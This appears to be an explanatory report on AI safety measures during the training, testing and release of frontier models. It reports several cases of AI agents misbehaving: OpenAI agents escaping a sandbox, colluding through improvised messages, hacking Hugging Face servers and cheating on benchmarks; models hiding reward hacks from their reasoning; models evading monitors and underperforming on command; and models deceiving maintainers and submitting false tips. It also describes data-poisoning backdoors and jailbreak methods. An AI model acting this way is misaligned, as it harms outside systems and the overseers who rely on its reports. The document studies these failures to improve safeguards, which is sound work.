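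Kutasov and colleagues used the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude in experiments on older Claude models to find out what kind of training would stop them misbehaving. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
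| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with Claude explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is the most surprising. Every example showed Claude resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet training on these examples removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Adding explanations removed far more of it.

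The advice data in the last row matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it looked quite unlike the test. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Claude generated each example by inventing a user with a difficult problem, drafting a reply and then rewriting it to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 percent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies.

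In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. They seem to have changed the model's general expectations of how an AI behaves. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

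A low misbehavior score on a test is much less informative if the model has learned only to pass that test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test, its score improved but its results on separate audits did not. The model trained on advice did better on the audits. They consider training on test-like dilemmas risky because it can remove the warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such data. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

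Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a gloomier summary of Anthropic's experience. It reported that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. The experiments, which used older models and a few kinds of test, showed that some training carries over but the obvious kind mostly doesn't. Lindsey was describing a broader effort on newer models. A developer can't assume the training that worked against blackmail will work against every other fault.

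The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests that the agents could optimize against, and no such test exists for a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

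### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means deliberately planting training examples that teach a model something harmful. Suppose an attacker publishes many web pages in which an unusual phrase always comes before advice to ignore the maximum dose of a medicine. A model trained on those pages may give the same advice whenever the phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. Engineers call this hidden link a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because a tester would have to type the right phrase.

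A filter for dangerous topics is a weak defence, since the planted pages may contain only everyday medical words. Recording where each document came from and when the developer collected it helps more. Removing duplicates limits how often an attacker can repeat the same page. File hashes can reveal changes made after a reviewer approved the data, but not poison that was already there. If someone discovers the poison later, good records let the developer identify which models were trained on the suspect source and withdraw or retrain them.

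The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on what the data is meant to teach the model. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately added false biology to training data, hoping to bury the true facts, but this didn't work well. Some of the false documents even raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps by familiarising them with the subject. The researchers suspect that text altered piece by piece doesn't teach a model a coherent false belief. A backdoor requires less learning, however, because the model only has to connect a phrase with a response.

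The smaller datasets used in post-training need particular protection. In the experiments on Claude, 3 million tokens of well-written advice were enough to change how a model behaved in a very different setting. An employee or contractor with access to such a dataset could presumably push the model in the opposite direction. The dataset is also small enough for people to check a good part of it, which is impossible with pre-training data.

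### Records and reviews

Procedural guardrails in this phase begin with documenting the data. A useful record lists the sources, filters, cut-offs and share of documents removed, along with what the developer measured afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

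Later parties then have to guess which method the developer used. If a model does badly on questions about viruses, a hospital can't tell whether the developer removed the subject from the training data or trained the model to avoid it. In the first case the hospital might supply the missing knowledge through retrieval, but in the second the model might still refuse to answer.

Reviews of a training run should start before the run, when someone who did not design it can check the data, the rewards and the conditions for stopping. During training, the team can test intermediate copies of the model as part of the developer's wider internal monitoring. Anthropic first assessed models for bad behaviour during training with the Claude 4 family, and found several problems, including a tendency to follow harmful instructions from operators. Moonshot's filter also began with a measurement of this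 kind, since the company had to notice the skill before it could look for its source.

Finding a fault at this stage costs less than finding it after launch, but only if someone has the authority to act on it. A reviewer who finds a bad reward three weeks into a run may be asking the company to throw away all the computing done so far. The developer should decide in advance who can pause a run and what evidence they need.

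### A penalty in the wrong place

Google made a mistake of this kind while training a Gemini model. Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google used a penalty to discourage the model from taking shortcuts. A typical shortcut in programming is changing a test so that a broken program passes. The training run accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

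*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that after the model was penalised for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, the shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

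The software ran as configured, so nothing crashed and no automatic error check would have stopped the run. An alarm based on the model's written reasoning would have been misleading, because it would have shown the problem shrinking. To catch the mistake, someone has to know what the penalty was for and count shortcuts by looking at the model's actions.

A simple check before the run could find this fault. The team uses the scoring program to score two records in which the model does the same things but mentions the shortcut in only one. If the honest record gets the lower score, the program is penalizing the model for mentioning the shortcut. The team can repeat the check with other pairs, such as a correct answer in plain language and a wrong one that sounds confident. During the run, reviewers can read a sample of the highest-scoring records, where a faulty reward is most likely to show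 up.

Such reviews may become harder. Lindsey reports that one recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The less a model writes down, the more reviewers have to rely on its actions and on tools that examine its internal signals.

### What the developer cannot foresee

Building is the natural phase for dealing with dangerous knowledge, general habits and poisoned data, because all three enter the weights during training. The developer knows much less at this stage about where the model will be used. The developer can train the model to rely on the documents it receives, which helps when a hospital's leaflet is correct but does harm when it is five years out of date. Training can also make the model careful with medicines in general, but the developer can't know that one hospital's calendar shows patients' names to anyone who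 books an appointment.

A developer can't filter out documents that don't exist yet. If a dangerous research paper is published after training, the model can still find it through a web search, and a model that reads well can use it. The developer also can't predict every ability that will emerge from ordinary training. For example, the hacking skill in Moonshot's model appeared while Moonshot was teaching it to write software.

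## Guardrails on models still inside the developer

A model can do harm before its release. During reinforcement learning, developers set it tasks and let it run code and use other software, so a model that has learned to hack can do so while it is still in training. It has similar opportunities during testing.

Guardrails added at release have no effect during training. A filter on a public chatbot checks messages between customers and the model, and a usage policy binds customers, but training involves no customers, and the tasks come from the developer's own software. The model may also not be well behaved yet, because models in development may not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

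Companies still wrote their safety rules mainly with release in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 barred the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". For hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The first model OpenAI gave that rating was Astra, in September 2026. By then, OpenAI models without the rating had hacked another company.

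### Why some tests run with safeguards off

A test of a dangerous ability is meant to show what the model can do. If the model refuses the task or a filter blocks its answer, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have succeeded. Someone who later gets round the safeguard could use the model's full ability. The developer also needs the result to decide how strong the finished product's safeguards should be. For these reasons, OpenAI ran its July 2026 hacking tests with reduced safeguards, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms.

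Refusals and blocking filters lower a model's score on such a test, but a monitor that watches for trouble doesn't, and a barrier between the test computers and the internet does so only if the model would have cheated. A developer therefore has a good reason to switch off the refusals but little reason, apart from cost, to remove the barrier or the monitor. Both are more important once the refusals are off, because the model will then attempt tasks it would otherwise have refused.

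### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into computers belonging to the model-sharing website Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running as many separate agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up the work.

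They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the AI tools it hosts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

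The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had also got by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the scoring program checked the method as well as the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

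Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the run had reinforced elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or scoring code, and that such cheating had become more common as the run went on. Persistence made the problem worse. In July, OpenAI had described another new model that often kept trying when it met a barrier, where earlier models would stop and return to the user.

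### What went wrong in the process

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at spotting exactly this behaviour.

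The other missing safeguards also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with the public ChatGPT product's standing instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack the surrounding computers more than a hundredfold.

People also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the earlier messages were. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had internet access again.

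Someone saw the behaviour in May, so the sensor in the four-part chain described earlier had worked, but no rule required a stop in response. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

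### OpenAI's new arrangements

OpenAI set out its first changes in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added others through the autumn. They rely on people to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Kind | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments for running a model's code | Technical | An unknown flaw or a wrong setting |
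| No live internet in training | Technical | A connection that nobody closed |
| Detectors that pass suspicious activity to automated investigators | Technical | Activity the detectors don't recognise |
| Alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light | Technical | A slow or failed investigation |
| Pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 more minutes | Procedural | Staff who don't answer, or hesitate to stop costly work |
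| Automatic pause if a model reaches the internet | Technical | A stop signal that doesn't get through |
| Control Room stop within 35 seconds | Technical, often after a human decision | Nobody giving the instruction |

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate virtual computer on which a model's code runs. OpenAI had sandboxes before the incident, but the agents got past them. The company now aims to arrange the barriers so that breaking one does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also has teams of its own models attack the barriers, and these red-teaming agents found ways out, which engineers could then close.

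The detectors work in stages to save compute. Simple classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and any written reasoning. For example, if the simple check added 1 percent to a session's compute and a full investigation used ten times as much compute as the session itself, investigating every session would multiply total compute by about eleven. If the check flagged 1 percent of sessions, investigating only those would bring the total extra compute to 11 percent.

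OpenAI says that monitoring a model uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it, although the figure varies a lot between tasks.

For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since anyone who wants to continue an expensive run has to show that it is safe. The pause still depends on people, though OpenAI's long-term aim is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

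The two time limits add up to about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the break-in developed over several days, but faster agents could do a lot of damage in an hour. The hour also starts only when the monitoring system detects something.

The changes also delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

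### The failed stop in September

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements took effect, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited access to the internet, although it was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web. The model used the access to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

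Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes since the spring, but the failure was now in the last step, responding to the alert. Acknowledging an alert evidently didn't guarantee that anyone would act on it. A rule that pauses a run only when nobody answers would not have helped, because someone had answered.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second halt in three months and that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. According to OpenAI, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company did not resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

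In November, OpenAI described a central stop system called Control Room. It connects every research task in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system fails closed, meaning that the models' output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, so in one important case, when a model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

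### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how the idea might apply to advanced AI. The argument normally concerns a finished system that is about to go into service, but on 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring something similar before anyone starts or continues a major reinforcement learning run.

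The argument has three main parts. The developer has to show that the model is unlikely to try anything dangerous, that it could not get out if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it if it did get out. Each part needs its own evidence. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what OpenAI expects:

- For the model's behaviour, people and software review the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
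- For containment, engineers secure both the sandbox and the computers that host it, attack them continually to find flaws, and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the developer shows that its detectors catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and sets a deadline for answering serious alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

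Someone else then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

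Most of these guardrails are procedural. The individual vetoes are a strong feature, because the run can't go ahead if the head of safety objects, even if a majority supports it. But everyone with a veto works for a company that wants the model, and the value of the dissenting report depends on how freely its author can criticise colleagues. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the leader of a run directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident.

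OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. OpenAI's existing safety case for the run in the September incident assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but this didn't stop the run. A useful safety case therefore has to include a test of the stop mechanism, preferably by triggering it during a harmless run and timing how long the model takes to stop.

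### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

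The cause was different from OpenAI's. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and nobody had checked that this was true. A sandbox that was harder to break out of would not have helped, because the connection was already open. A short technical check would have helped, in which software tries to reach an outside address before each run and cancels the run if it succeeds. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a later, much larger search that traced four cases to tests built by the same partner.

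Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, along with some training. It also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first is safer than alerting a person first, because the model could otherwise act before the person responds.

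Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

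In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police could have looked for the tip if they had known about it. Even a complete record of a model's actions is of little use to the people affected until someone reviews it and notifies them.

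OpenAI had a similar delay. One of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Under its new guidelines for training, the company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after an investigation.

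### The UK institute's test

Government testers can make the same kind of mistake. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that October.

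The institute later replayed the scenario to find the cause, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which is evidence against the possible explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of an exercise. When the testers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A model's good answers about ethics are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task, and a warning in its instructions can't replace a barrier.

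Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Some of it may come from better training, and some from models behaving well because they suspect a test.

Some tests need internet access, such as those that measure how well a model does research online. Testers can still restrict the model to an approved list of sites, or let it read pages but not submit anything. Finished products often have similar limits on tools, but the limits are more necessary when testers have removed the model's other safeguards.

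### Whether EU law covers these tests

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

The case for exemption is strongest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. The same article removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached the real world by accidentally escaping a laboratory, which does not fit that definition well.

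Other parts of the Act support the opposite view. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect their models and the computers they run on, and to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from the models' development, sale or use. The duty to address risks from development would have much less effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it hardly seems to cover Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released months before the false police tip.

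OpenAI's procedures under the Act, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, cover models that the company has released. They cover internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades oversight. That would leave much of the testing in 2026 to the company's voluntary rules.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. It now plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The best-known incidents happened in July, before those powers began, although the developers' duties had already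 applied for a year. If the Commission goes ahead, it will probably have to decide whether its powers cover the July incidents and how far the exemption extends.

In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says AI agents escaped their testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state did not wait for a law written for such tests, and it wants a court order that would require safeguards.

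## The decision to release

After training and testing a model, a developer has to decide whether outsiders may use it. Large AI companies do this at a release gate, which requires a decision based on stated evidence before a model moves to its next stage. SAGE, the gate described earlier, would automatically keep an unready model offline. The gates companies actually use are mostly procedural. Software produces test results, and people interpret them.

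### The parts of a gate

The decision draws on four main kinds of evidence. Ability tests show how much harm the model could do or help someone do. Red teamers attack the model to find ways around its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters. Other tests measure how reliably those safeguards stop known kinds of harmful requests. If staff already use the model, monitoring alerts show how it behaves on real work.

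Reviewers compare this evidence with a threshold the company set beforehand. A model can pass because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because its safeguards are strong enough to contain that ability. Lack of ability is usually easier to show, but as models improve, the company can no longer make that argument and has to rely on its safeguards.

Usually one group recommends a decision and more senior people make it. They can release the model, restrict it to certain users or functions, delay it while engineers improve the safeguards, or drop it. If a company never delays or drops a model, outsiders can't tell whether its release review is more than a formality.

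### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
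| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

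OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework uses a much lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It requires OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high. If OpenAI releases a model, it must explain in writing why it accepts the risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

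To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs quick tests that approximate the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule the ability out. If the score is high, experts investigate further, because the score doesn't prove that the model has the ability. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out an ability. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model was.

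OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and this standard is its weak point. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance. In contrast, SAGE's rule requires the measured risk to be below a stated number. Outsiders can check whether a company met that number, even if it was badly chosen.

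### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI now reviews a model before staff use it as well as before the public does. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

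At OpenAI, a model runs in isolation during research, but once staff use it for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor before staff start using it.

Some of these tests check for a particular failure, such as slipping past a security restriction. Another replays records of earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to measure how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also uses the same classifiers for hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public. By default, staff who use Codex must turn on Auto-Review, which assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user.

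Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the model with automated tools and looks again at the alerts raised while staff were using it. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

Staff use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that appeared when a limited number of staff used a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring access for some staff. But employees are a poor sample of the public because few of them are likely to try to misuse the model. A month of internal use without incidents is therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguards will hold against people who do.

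### Gates at other companies

Anthropic bases its release decisions on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the February 2026 version, the company moved away from an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and towards regular Risk Reports in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its biology thresholds resemble OpenAI's, with a lower one for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold.

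The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company tests for early warnings so that it can prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case and have it reviewed before public release. For some abilities that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind also requires this review for large-scale internal use.

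NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, uses a risk framework from 2025 to score models from 1 to 5, and the level of approval depends on the score. Engineers document the test results for low-scoring models. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and a score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

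| Developer | What triggers stricter treatment | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in one of three areas | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Ability thresholds, with Risk Reports on the remaining danger | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests and critical capability levels | Internal safety councils |
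| NVIDIA | A risk score from 1 to 5 | Engineers, a business head or a committee |

NVIDIA's ladder saves senior people's time for the cases that need it, but if an engineer gives a dangerous model an initial score of 2, the committee may never hear of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reduce this risk by testing every important new model for the same few abilities, though they can still miss an ability they don't test for.

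### How red teaming works

A red team starts with something the model should not do, such as writing working attack software. Its testers ask for it directly, then reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or keep pressing over a long conversation. Engineers call a successful trick a jailbreak. If the model reads web pages or documents, testers may also hide instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection. The developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again.

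OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using internal testers, outside testers and automated attackers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It also retried jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Passing these repeat tests shows that engineers have closed the known gaps, but it is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI (2025) had earlier widened the search by testing models in public jailbreak contests and inviting safety researchers to apply for early access.

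Even a clean result leaves a lot of room for failure. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the testers, but they will look for methods that the testers didn't try.

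Red teams also tend to look for harms that somebody has already named. A search for jailbreaks, for example, won't reveal that a model flatters its users, because flattery doesn't involve obeying a forbidden request.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model with this fault on 25 April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

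The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically report flattery, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and the users' response, and launched the update.

The likely cause was a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. People often prefer answers that agree with them, which may also explain why the trial users' reactions gave no warning.

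Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to an early trial. Under the new rule, a tester's sense that something is wrong can outweigh a good score. The rule will be hardest to follow when the score is very good and the launch date is close.

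### Releasing the first Critical model

OpenAI first put its highest threshold, Critical, to real use with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI suspended a good deal of work, but on 18 August it reported that some training and testing of Astra already met its new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. In late September, after the release, OpenAI was still working on a framework for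 its new training practices. It was therefore still deciding what its strictest rule should require in practice when the rule first applied.

OpenAI chose safeguards that included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. An OpenAI vice president warned that the protections might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026).

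The evidence on Astra was mixed. It resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. It succeeded when OpenAI told it to perform badly on tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

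Unlike SAGE, OpenAI's gate lets the company judge the evidence as a whole, so better behaviour could compensate for worse monitorability. The company had some grounds for this, since Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to. It also extended its monitoring to every public session in which Astra uses tools. Still, OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaved better came partly from monitors, and Astra was better than Sol at evading them.

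Less than four weeks after the release, the UK AI Security Institute published a less favourable result: in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Astra created false identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and added malicious code to public software projects. The two results are compatible because OpenAI simulated everyday programming work, which gives a model little reason to attack anyone. The verdict on a model therefore depends heavily on which situations the testers choose.

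### Two models held back

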